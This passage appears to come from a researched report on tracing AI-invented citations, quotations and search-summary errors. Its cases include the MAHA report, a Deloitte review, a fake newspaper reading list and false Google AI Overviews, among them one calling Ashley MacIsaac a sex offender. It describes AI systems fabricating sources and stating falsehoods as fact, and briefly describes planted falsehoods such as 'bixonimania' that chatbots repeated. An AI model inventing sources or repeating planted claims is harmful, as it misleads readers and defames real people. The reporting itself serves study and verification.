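Publishing the fake as an image, as with *Varghese*, is a reasonable compromise in many cases, though a weaker one than in 2023 because AI systems now read text in images better. Courts could also leave a harmful fake out of the published judgment but record it in a list that other courts and researchers can consult on request. Anyone consulting the list could then discover that two litigants had cited the same invented case, but the case's name would not appear where a search engine would find it.

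## Invented sources in government reports, newspapers, books and library requests

A court filing normally stays on the docket after a judge finds fake cases in it, but a government can replace a report on its own website, which removes the fake sources from the official copy.

### Archived copies of the MAHA report

On 22 May 2025 the US government's "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) Commission, led by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report on chronic disease in children. A week later, *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don't Exist*, an article by the Washington news site NOTUS, revealed that seven of the report's more than 500 sources seemed to be imaginary. Reporters had looked for the papers in the journals and asked the supposed authors about them. Epidemiologist Katherine Keyes said she had researched teenagers' mental health but had not written the paper the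 report credited to her.

The lung specialist Harold Farber denied writing "Overprescribing of oral corticosteroids for children with asthma". When the reporters searched Google for that exact title, the only result was the MAHA report. So whoever compiled the footnotes probably didn't copy this one from another web page, though they could have copied it from an unpublished document.

Journalists who retold the story introduced small errors. Tuquero (2025), in *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.’s MAHA report*, counts four nonexistent papers instead of seven, perhaps because NOTUS had described only four in detail. NOTUS and Tuquero also give different titles for Keyes's supposed paper, one with "substance abuse" and the other with "substance use". An exact search for one version would miss the other, so when tracing this fake it is safer to take the title from a saved copy of the report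 itself.

Some of the web addresses contained the string "oaicite", a tag that ChatGPT users had seen in its output, and this was the best evidence of AI use. The Daily Herald's *White House MAHA Report may have garbled science by using AI*, a reprint of a Washington Post story, calls it a definitive sign that AI had collected the research. But one tag was attached to a real article about baby formula, so the tags alone don't show that an OpenAI product invented Keyes's paper.

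The report's footnotes also cited a *U.S. News & World Report* article about school recess twice, crediting it once to "Mlynek" and once to "Spiegel". Kate Rix wrote it. A footnote copied from one place to another would probably have the same wrong name in both, so a model more likely produced the two references separately.

The White House blamed "formatting issues" and would not say whether anyone had used AI. NOTUS reports that within hours of the first story, the White House had replaced all seven fake citations, five with completely different references and two with real work by the same authors. Tuquero compared the new version with an archived one and found that some of the claims had changed too.

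| Claim in the original report | Invented source | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| 25–40% of mild asthma cases are overprescribed | Farber's paper on corticosteroids | Says there is evidence of overprescription, without the figures, and cites a real study by Farber |
| About 20–25% of adolescents reported anxiety symptoms and 15–20% depressive symptoms | Keyes's paper in *JAMA Pediatrics* | Cites KFF, a health policy organisation, whose figures are 21% and 17% |
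| Advertising of antidepressants is linked to inappropriate requests from parents | A 2009 paper credited to Robert Findling | Says advertising "is believed to encourage" use of such drugs, and cites a 2006 study |

The asthma figure could itself serve as a marker. Farber calls it an overgeneralisation of his research, and the government dropped it within a day or so of the first story. A later document that gives 25–40% very likely took it from the original report or from coverage of the scandal, even if it cites neither. The anxiety figures are useless for this because a writer could get nearly the same numbers from KFF.

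An earlier version of the file noted specific changes beside five citations, and its name contained the dates 24, 26 and 27 May. According to NOTUS, the White House removed those notes on 29 May, after reporters began finding more mistakes, and stopped marking its changes. It altered at least 18 citations. Copies in the Wayback Machine show that it made one batch of corrections between 10:15 a.m. and 3:28 p.m. that day. The Washington Post found that one "oaicite" tag had disappeared between 1 p.m. and 2:30 p.m. and another that evening.

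By the next morning, the official file contained neither the seven fakes nor those tags, so the saved copies are needed to show that they were once there. The archive's timestamps are also good evidence because the White House does not control them. However, two copies show only that the file changed at some point between them. The White House kept updating the report into the night, and a version that was online for half an hour could easily have been replaced before anyone saved it.

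One of the replacement sources, cited for a claim about psychotherapy in children, was a study by the psychologist Pim Cuijpers, who told NOTUS that it covered only adults. The claim stayed in place while its sources changed, and the new source didn't support it either, so the report's writers probably started with the claim and looked for a citation afterwards.

### Deloitte's invented book and quotation

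Deloitte also quietly replaced a report, but it admitted in the new version that it had used AI. The Australian government had paid the consulting firm about A$440,000 to review the computer system that automatically penalises people on welfare. In a letter to the government, Deloitte dated the report to 4 July 2025 and the first critical newspaper article to 22 August.

Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, had spotted the problem. One footnote cited pages 47–9 of *The Rule of Law and Administrative Justice in the Welfare State: A Study of Centrelink*, supposedly a 2021 book by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford. A book on Centrelink, Australia's welfare agency, would have been in Rudge's field. He said he knew at once that the book was either invented by AI or "the world's best kept secret", according to Briefly's *Law Professor Catches Deloitte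 Using Made-Up AI Hallucinations In Government Report*.

An expert who doesn't recognize a book has only a reason to check, since nobody has heard of every book. Rudge was unusually well placed to question and check this one because the title named his own specialty and a publisher whose list anyone can search. A general reader would have had no reason to doubt it.

According to AI Incident Database's *Deloitte report suspected of containing AI invented quote* (2025), he then found that the report contained an apparently invented quotation from a leading court case on "robo-debt", Australia's unlawful scheme for automatically claiming back welfare payments. The quotation is easier to disprove than the book because the judgment is a single public text. It also matters more, as Rudge pointed out, because it misstated the law to a government that would rely on the report.

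The department put the revised version on its website on 3 October, the Friday before a long weekend in much of Australia. RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025) says the revision removed more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes, and that Deloitte had rewritten the reference list. According to Fortune (2025), the new version disclosed the use of Azure OpenAI, a Microsoft service that provides OpenAI's models, and maintained that the corrections did not affect the findings. Deloitte also refunded part of its fee. The disclosure makes AI invention the most likely explanation for the nonexistent references, but it doesn't identify which passages the model supplied.

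It is unclear whether any later document relied on the fakes. The original report was public for weeks before the first newspaper article, so somebody could have copied the false quotation into a submission or a policy paper. The Nightly's *Law lecturer Christopher Rudge slams Deloitte’s government-funded report written with AI* quotes a department spokesperson saying staff were still working on the substance of the report. Reliance on that substance would be hard to trace, because a policy paper would cite Deloitte and would not need to mention Crawford.

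A search for the book's title would also turn up false leads. DEWR, the department that commissioned the report, has released emails that include a journalist's enquiry quoting the full fake reference. The title therefore appears in a second government document, but only because the journalist was asking whether the book was real.

### A film from a style guide

The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador released a 418-page plan for its schools and universities, the Education Accord, on 28 August 2025. Two weeks later the broadcaster CBC reported that at least 15 of the plan's sources did not exist. Academics at the province's Memorial University suspected that AI had generated them.

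One of the 15 was a 2008 National Film Board film called *Schoolyard Games*, which a spokesperson for the board said does not exist. Price (2025), in *Canada*, quotes CBC's discovery that the exact citation appears in a University of Victoria style guide, among made-up examples that show students how to format a reference. A person had invented it to illustrate formatting, as Elsevier did with the phantom reference that Harzing traced.

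This shows that a chatbot did not invent *Schoolyard Games*, but one could still have put it in the plan. The authors might have used the guide as a template and left a sample entry behind. A chatbot could also have found the guide on the web, or learned the sample in training, and offered it as a real source. Checking the other 14 against the guide would help. If several were also samples, a forgotten template would be the better explanation. If none were, *Schoolyard Games* might be an exception in a list that a model had mostly made up.

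The education minister, Bernard Davis, flatly denied that AI was involved. According to the local radio station VOCM (2025), he called it "preposterous" to think someone would ask AI for a complete accord with 450 citations. He also said he did not yet know how the errors had occurred, which makes his denial hard to credit. His argument does not rule out AI use, because 15 of the 450 citations were fake, about 3%, and a person could write the entire plan and still ask a chatbot for a few sources.

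### Quotations from living people

On 12 May 2026, the filmmaker Steven Rosenbaum published *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI affects our idea of truth. Five days later, The New York Times asked him about several quotations that seemed false or misattributed, and the next evening he confirmed that AI had made them up. He had used ChatGPT and Claude to research, write and edit the book, so either could have produced each quotation.

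The people he had quoted could judge whether the quotations reflected how they spoke and what they thought. The technology journalist Kara Swisher complained that hers made her sound uptight, and the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett said that hers misrepresented her views on emotion. Their judgment is valuable evidence because no database holds everything a person has said, so failing to find a spoken remark proves very little.

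An invention is harder to recognize when it is close to the truth. A quotation from the philosopher Lee McIntyre contained several false words, but he said it did not misrepresent his views. He might well have accepted it as his own if nobody had compared it with the original. In another case, the book quoted the data journalist Meredith Broussard accurately but gave the source as her own book, *Artificial Unintelligence*, when she had made the remark in an interview.

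Rosenbaum promised to correct future editions, so if the Swisher quotation turns up in an essay next year, it probably came from the first edition or from something that quoted it. Unlike the White House, his publisher cannot replace copies it has already sold. *Wired* printed an excerpt on 14 May, but its editors said they had verified every quotation in it. If they did, the fakes are unlikely to have spread through the excerpt.

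### One reading list in two newspapers

On 20 May 2025 a Bluesky user posted a photo of a summer reading list in the Chicago Sun-Times. It recommended *Tidewater Dreams* by Isabel Allende and *The Rainmakers* by Percival Everett, neither of which exists. Only five of the 15 books were real, according to WBHM's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers*. To check that the photo wasn't a hoax, Kelly Jensen, a former librarian who edits the website Book Riot, looked up the page in a library database of Chicago newspapers. Xataka On's *The Chicago Sun-Times Published a Summer Reading List* quotes her post confirming that the paper had printed it.

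The Philadelphia Inquirer had published the same list on 15 May, three days before the date on the Sun-Times version. Both newspapers had bought a 56-page supplement called "Heat Index" from King Features, which is owned by the magazine publisher Hearst and sells comics and columns to newspapers. The earlier date therefore doesn't show that the Sun-Times copied the Inquirer. 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times* reports that nobody at the Sun-Times's owner had reviewed the supplement, because they assumed that the supplier had editors.

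The lists matched too closely for separate invention to be plausible. A chatbot might give two journalists the same imaginary Allende novel, but it was very unlikely to give both the same ten fake books, with the same descriptions, alongside the same five real ones. Either one list was copied from the other or both came from the same supplier, and the supplement's licence showed that the supplier was shared.

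The freelance writer Marco Buscaglia admitted using AI and not checking its output. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A syndicated supplement published in The Inquirer had AI-generated content* (2025), he says he put the package together in February, about three months before it was published. The publication date, like the date of Feldman's brief, is therefore a poor guide to which model he used.

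King Features first said that a "handful" of publications had used the supplement. Two days later, Bauder (2025) reported in *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list* that the company said only the Sun-Times and the Inquirer had. One could test this claim by searching other newspapers from that week for *Nightshade Market*, a novel that the list credited to Min Jin Lee. Both papers have removed the supplement from their digital editions, so the search would need print copies or a library database like Jensen's.

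Some titles on the list would work less well as markers because real books share them. Canton Public Library's *What to Do with Fake Book Recommendations?*, which goes through the list and suggests real books to read instead, points out that other authors have written books called *Hurricane Season*, *Migrations* and *Salt & Honey*. Searching for one of these titles alone would return mostly real books, so the marker has to be the title together with the wrong author.

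The coverage also contains some traceable copying. 404 Media's *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist* shortened the Allende title to *Tidewater*, and so did the Inquirer's article, which cites 404 Media. The Inquirer had published the full list itself, but its reporter seems to have taken the title from 404 Media. The Canton library lists Andy Weir's imaginary novel as *The Lost Algorithm* instead of *The Last Algorithm*. If this error turns up elsewhere, it is weaker evidence of copying, because anyone might make the same slip.

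### Requests for works that do not exist

beSpacific's *Librarians Are Being Asked to Find AI-Hallucinated Books* quotes Eddie Kristan, a reference librarian who has been receiving requests for AI-invented books since late 2022. The problem got worse in the summer of 2025, when readers of the newspapers' list came in asking for its fake titles. A search for later documents containing the titles would have missed these readers because they had not published anything.

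Kristan looks for a requested title in his library's catalogue and then in WorldCat, which combines library catalogues from around the world. If a supposedly ordinary book is in neither, he starts to suspect AI. He allows that it could be something libraries rarely catalogue, such as a homemade magazine. It could also be a self-published book on Amazon, which is one way AI-generated books reach the market. If someone published a novel called *Nightshade Market*, the title would stop being false, much as Agloe did when a fishing lodge took its name.

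Unlike someone reading a reference list, a librarian can also ask the person who wants the work where they heard of it. Some of Kristan's patrons tell him it was from a chatbot. They might still have the conversation on their phones, with the system's name and the question they asked, which anyone trying to re-run the prompt later would need.

Library requests can also expose invented references in published articles. A psychologist at the Royal Hallamshire Hospital in England could not find two references from an article on the mental effects of bowel surgery, in the journal *Digestive Diseases and Sciences*, and asked the hospital librarian, Jessica Waite, for help. Retraction Watch reports that Waite opened the cited journal issues and found other articles where the two papers should have been. She then checked the whole list and found that 12 of the 14 references, all missed by the journal's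 reviewers and editors, did not exist.

The article's author said that she had submitted the wrong draft. She said she had used AI while revising and had left in some of the false references that appeared because she thought they might be real but hard to find. Her explanation is believable, since a failed search can mean either that a source is fake or that it is hard to find. She gave Retraction Watch a corrected list of 21 sources, but it could verify only four. She then sent a third list of 25, which all seemed real. The first correction added new fakes, so anyone tracing them would need every version, as with the Louisiana lawyer's brief.

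Nobody has a good count of such requests. The Library of Virginia estimates that AI generates about 15% of the reference questions it receives by email, according to Gizmodo's *Librarians Are Tired of Being Accused of Hiding Secret Books*. That is one library's guess, and it includes questions about real works. Still, requests are among the few signs of what chatbots tell people who never publish anything. If two strangers asked for the same fake title before it had appeared in any document, the best explanation would be that chatbots had invented it more than once.

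In December 2025 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which keeps a large historical archive, warned that chatbots were inventing references to its records. The ICRC's *Important notice* mentions invented catalogue numbers, document descriptions and platforms. Two of the inventions were the *Journal of International Relief* and the International Humanitarian Digital Repository, according to Scientific American's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*. The notice overstates the problem by claiming that chatbots always produce an answer, since some do decline, but they evidently answer often enough to create extra work for archivists.

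It is fairly easy to show that an invented journal doesn't exist, because many libraries would hold a real one. But a letter or case file may exist in a single copy that only one archive has described. Sarah Falls of the Library of Virginia says, in an article excerpted by Briefly, that her staff find it much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist. A false catalogue number makes this easier, because the archive issued the real numbers and can check the request against its own register. If the chatbot gave only a plausible description, the archivist may have to search the boxes.

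Readers do not always believe the answer. According to heise online's *AI*, the ICRC felt it had to add that a missing document does not mean it is withholding information.

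## False claims in AI search summaries and where they were repeated

A library patron who asks for an imaginary book gives the librarian a title to look up, but most people who read a false answer at the top of a Google search tell nobody. Google began placing AI-written answers, called AI Overviews, above its other results in 2024. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites Google's figure of more than 2 billion people for their audience.

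### How a summary goes wrong

Google's software retrieves web pages related to a search, and a version of its Gemini model uses them to write an AI Overview, which appears with links to supporting pages. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and got an Overview for 13.7% of them, but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. Nearly 30% of the sites the Overviews linked to did not appear on the first page of ordinary results.

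The links in AI Overviews don't always lead to the source of a claim. Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, points out that outsiders cannot see what text Google gives to Gemini. The model may draw on parts of a linked page other than the passage Google highlights, or on pages Google does not list.

AI search engines sometimes invent part of an answer. In an example from *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), someone asked Perplexity and Arc about "Jevin's theory of social echoes", which does not exist. Both described it confidently, with graphs and bogus references. The user had supplied the theory's name, so only the details that the search engines added could serve as new markers of AI-generated text.

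A model can also misread a page. Google told one user that there was no record of Yo-Yo Ma joining the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but linked to the organisation's list of members, which included him. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of a New York Times article, also describes a man who asked when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. Google answered that there were no credible reports of his death, directly above a newspaper headline about it. Denials like these are poor markers of AI-generated text, because anyone who failed to find the record might write the same thing.

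In other cases the model reads the page correctly, but the page is false or a joke. *AI Overviews*, a Google blog post about early mistakes, explains why the feature gave a serious answer to the question "How many rocks should I eat?" Almost nobody had asked this before, and one of the few pages on the subject was satire that a geological software company had republished.

An AI search summary can create a new marker only by inventing a claim or misreading a source. Somebody who repeats the advice to eat rocks could have read the original satire without using AI. Even a misreading may produce a claim that people were already making. Domus' *How’s Google’s AI-powered search, Overviews, performing?* (2024) reports that an Overview presented Barack Obama as a Muslim based on an academic paper that debunked the idea. That rumour was already in circulation, so its appearance in a later document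 would be very weak evidence that the text came from AI.

### How often summaries are wrong

The best measurement from 2026 uses the same set of trending searches. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery split 7,491 Overviews into 98,020 claims and had a language model compare each one with the full text of the linked pages. Two people rechecked 100 of the model's judgments and agreed with 98.

| Result of the comparison | Claims | Share |
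|---|---|---|
| A linked page supports the claim | 87,204 | 89.0% |
| No linked page mentions it | 6,840 | 7.0% |
| A linked page contradicts it | 2,609 | 2.7% |
| The linked pages disagree with one another | 1,367 | 1.4% |

About 11% of claims lacked proper support. The true figure is probably lower, because the team did not read links to social media and video sites. If those sites supported every doubtful claim they could have supported, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also inflated the 11% figure, because the numbers on the linked pages had often changed by the time the team's software fetched them.

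The 11% measures how often Google departs from its sources, so it helps estimate how often Google creates new markers. It is a poor measure of how often the answers are false, because a claim that people should eat rocks would count as supported if the linked page recommended it.

The AI company Oumi, working for The New York Times, put 4,326 factual questions with known answers to Google. Its AI Overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026. Google objected that the test contains wrong answers and does not resemble real searches. The first objection probably matters little, since Webb notes that Gemini models' scores on a corrected version are within about 3% of their scores on the original. The second is stronger, because the test's questions were chosen to be difficult. However, Oumi judged only the answer to each question, so an Overview marked correct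 could still contain a false detail.

The Times concluded that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is 51 million, so the Times seems to have assumed that every search produces an Overview. If only 13.7% did, as in the trending searches, there would be about 7 million wrong answers an hour.

The article also says that correct answers lacked full support 37% of the time in October and 56% in February. According to Webb, those are percentages of all the answers compared, including wrong ones. Among correct answers alone, the figures work out to about 42% and 60%. If a later article repeats 37% and 56% as shares of correct answers, the figures very likely came from the Times, directly or indirectly. The comparison covered only 158 questions, so the rise itself is uncertain.

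Estimates of how often health claims are supported depend heavily on the method. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found support for 94.8% of health claims, while Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Does the Citation Matter?* that 56.7% of linked statements had support. Agnoli's team used 3,611 questions from a medical benchmark, which averaged 44 words and were much harder than a typical trending search. They also checked each statement against the pages linked to it, whereas the larger study by Xu's team accepted support from any page linked in the Overview. Agnoli's method is more useful for tracing because it tests whether the page linked beside a claim supports it.

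### Proving what a summary said

A Google AI Overview usually leaves no public record. Google may answer the same search correctly once and wrongly a few seconds later. The wording of a search can also affect the answer. Researchers at Queensland University of Technology collected results for a week in January 2026, comparing neutral searches with ones that implied belief in a conspiracy theory. ČT24's *Přehledy od AI v Googlu mohou podporovat šíření konspirací, popsala studie* reports that some of the conspiratorial searches about "15-minute cities", the planning idea of keeping services close to homes, produced claims of surveillance and control.

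Failing to reproduce an answer is therefore weak evidence that Google never gave it. The usual proof is a screenshot, which people can fake. Search Engine Land reports that Google dismissed many of the early examples as doctored images of Overviews that never appeared. Google had an interest in saying so, and outsiders can't check its logs.

A dated series of searches is much better evidence than a single image. In a German case, companies complained that Google's AI Overviews linked them to an alleged fraud scheme. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the court record includes searches on 26 January and 10 February 2026 that returned similar answers. The companies had sent Google a formal warning before the second search. The two searches show that the answer appeared more than once and was still appearing after the warning.

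The Munich court also found that the Overview had arranged material from several websites under themes that no single source used. That arrangement could be a marker, since someone who had read only the original pages would be unlikely to reproduce it. Richard Connor reported for Deutsche Welle that the court ordered Google to stop spreading the false claims and pay 80% of the legal costs. Google said it would appeal, so the ruling was not final.

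### Glue on pizza

In May 2024 Google advised people to put glue in pizza sauce to stop the cheese sliding off. Fortune (2024) quotes it as saying to "mix about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce". The Daily Dot's *Google’s news AI search pulls answers from decade-old Reddit troll post* has slightly different wording, in which the glue gives the sauce "more tackiness". Google may have produced two answers, or a journalist may have misquoted one. It is hard to tell which without the original screenshots or Google's logs.

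The Daily Dot and 404 Media traced Google's glue advice to an 11-year-old comment in which a Reddit user called "Fucksmith" recommended Elmer's school glue. The match is convincing because very few people would give such advice, even as a joke. Google had repeated a false claim written by a human, so the glue advice was a marker of the Reddit comment before it was a marker of AI-generated text.

Google stopped showing Overviews for searches that had triggered the advice. Then Colin McMillen, a former Google employee, searched for "how much glue to add to pizza" and got another Overview. 9to5Google and Android Authority report that it drew on news articles about the original mistake. The Verge got the same result, but a day later 9to5Google could not get an Overview for that search and thought Google had disabled it. By 12 June, Roytburg (2024) was calling glue a "persistent recommendation"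 in *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back*.

The loop resembles citogenesis, but the articles had reported the advice as a blunder, so the later Overview misrepresented them as well as repeating them. McMillen's search was also worded as if glue belongs on pizza, and few people would type it unless they had already heard the story. The incident is good evidence that press coverage can feed an error back into search, but weak evidence that many people received the advice again.

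The glue-on-pizza claim is now almost useless as a marker, because a text that mentions it could have taken it from the Reddit comment, either AI Overview, or any of the articles about them.

### A cancelled concert and cancelled contracts

A false summary can also affect people's decisions without anyone copying it into a document. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac was due to play for the Sipekne'katik First Nation, an Indigenous community north of Halifax, on 19 December 2025. Muskoka Radio reports that the community cancelled the concert after members of the public complained about an Overview that called him a convicted sex offender. Godin reports in *AI misinformation leads to ‘mistaken identity,’ concert cancellation* that the information was about another person, from Newfoundland.

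Google had apparently attached another person's criminal record to MacIsaac's name. The error is a good marker for tracing the text because the convictions may be real but should not appear in a biography of MacIsaac. The link between the Overview and the cancellation is also unusually well supported. According to the radio station CKOM, the First Nation confronted MacIsaac with the summary before cancelling, and later apologised publicly.

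In February 2026 MacIsaac sued Google for defamation in Ontario. His statement of claim says the summary listed convictions for sexual assault, luring a child online and assault causing bodily harm. CKOM's report covers the filing of the suit, so these are his allegations, not court findings.

The evidence is weaker in the case of Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, because it depends on what former customers told the company. PPC Land reports that sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. The government had never sued Wolf River, but customers said they had backed out after reading in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices.

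The company and four of its officers sued Google on 11 March 2025. Minnesota Lawyer's *Solar firm sues Google over AI-generated false claims* (2025) reports that the company claims to have lost hundreds of thousands of dollars in contracts. It blames both Overviews and Google's autocomplete, the search suggestions that appear as a person types. This makes it harder to trace lost contracts to Overviews, since a suggestion may have put off a customer who never read one. Customers can also have several reasons for cancelling. Search histories saved in their Google accounts might show what they typed and when, but probably not the answer they got.

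According to Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models*, Wolf River alleged in its complaint that none of the pages Google linked to mentioned such a lawsuit. If so, Google was not repeating one of those pages. It may have invented the lawsuit or confused Wolf River with another company, but the links can't show which because they may be incomplete. The case moved to federal court in 2025, and the accounts from that year predate any ruling on whether Google defamed the company.

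### From a summary into other documents

There seem to be few dated examples of an error that originated in an AI search summary and was later repeated as fact in a newspaper, on Wikipedia or in a public document. One of the better examples is a British prosecutor who cited an invented precedent, apparently from an AI response to an internet search. This could happen much more often than has been recorded, because an author who takes a fact from an AI Overview has no permanent page to cite and may cite one of the pages it links to instead.

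The Times article describes an error that would be nearly impossible to trace. Google's AI Overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but a Jamaican newspaper had reported the opening in May 1986. The Wikipedia page that Google linked to gave both years. A travel guide that gives 1987 could have taken the date from the Overview, Wikipedia or an older source.

There is somewhat better evidence that chatbots take material from AI-written reference sites. Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia* describes tests by The Guardian in which GPT-5.2 cited Grokipedia on the Iranian government's links to a telecommunications company and on the British historian Richard Evans. Grokipedia is an AI-generated encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI.

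A citation to Grokipedia shows that text from one AI system can reach people through another, even if they never visit the encyclopedia. But the citation doesn't show that a particular claim is false or that it started in Grokipedia, which may have taken it from a newspaper. Showing that an error spread this way would require a false statement that appeared in Grokipedia before anywhere else and a later chatbot answer that repeated it.

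The fact-checking organisation Full Fact has started keeping records that could reveal such chains. Since February 2026 its staff have asked several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about a claim just before publishing an article on it, then asked again afterwards. In the first five months they recorded 39 major errors. Some answers improved within days and often cited Full Fact's article, which shows that the correction had reached the chatbots. One Gemini model falsely said that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and linked to the kind of fake news articles that Full Fact often debunks.

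When Full Fact asked ChatGPT about a video of a fire near Glasgow Central Station, it said the video matched footage from the Israeli outlet N12, posted on 26 October 2024, of a fire on Corkidi Street in Tel Aviv. This error would make a good marker because the same combination of outlet, date and street is very unlikely to arise twice by accident. If it appeared under the same video in a later news report, it could be compared with the dated answer in Full Fact's record. That record wouldn't prove that Full Fact was the first to receive the answer from ChatGPT.

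### Falsehoods with a known start

Some people have planted a falsehood to see where it spreads. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a blog post that ranked himself first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs and described an imaginary championship in South Dakota. When he searched Google a day later, it listed him first and cited his victory at the championship.

Germain knew the championship was fake and knew when he had published it, so Google's answer almost certainly came from his post. Google objected that people rarely make such searches. That may limit the harm, but it does not weaken the evidence of copying.

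In a longer experiment, the researcher Osmanovic Thunström and colleagues introduced an invented disease called bixonimania through two blog posts and two preprints in early 2024, Smithsonian Magazine reports. They named the lead author Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, which translates to "lying loser". According to Futurism, the papers also referred to *Star Trek* and *The Simpsons*, so a human reader should have noticed the joke.

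Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity nevertheless treated the disease as real. ChatGPT told *Nature* that the disease was probably made up or a fringe label, but said a few days later that it was real. A single sensible answer is therefore weak evidence that a planted falsehood has not reached a model.

Bixonimania also reached a medical journal. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers at an Indian medical institute cited the fake preprints in a paper in *Cureus*, which the journal later retracted. *Cureus* retracted the paper only after *Nature* asked about it, according to the newsletter aicentral.

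The team knew who had invented the disease and when, whereas people tracing an accidental canary usually have to work that out. A distinctive made-up name is also very unlikely to arise independently, so a match is overwhelming evidence of a shared source. Anyone planning such an experiment can test this by asking the chatbots about the name before planting it.

Knowing where the false claims began does not show how they spread. A chatbot could have found the preprints through a web search or learned about the disease in training. The references in the *Cureus* paper could have come from a chatbot or from a researcher who found the preprints directly. Osmanovic Thunström blames researchers who use AI tools to compile citations without checking them, which is plausible, but only the people who wrote the paper could confirm it.

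People who retold the story also added errors. In May a viral thread claimed that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with bixonimania. The aicentral newsletter points out that this figure was OpenAI's estimate of how many health questions ChatGPT receives each day. The same newsletter wrongly says that peer reviewers at *Cureus*, rather than the paper's authors, cited the fake preprints.
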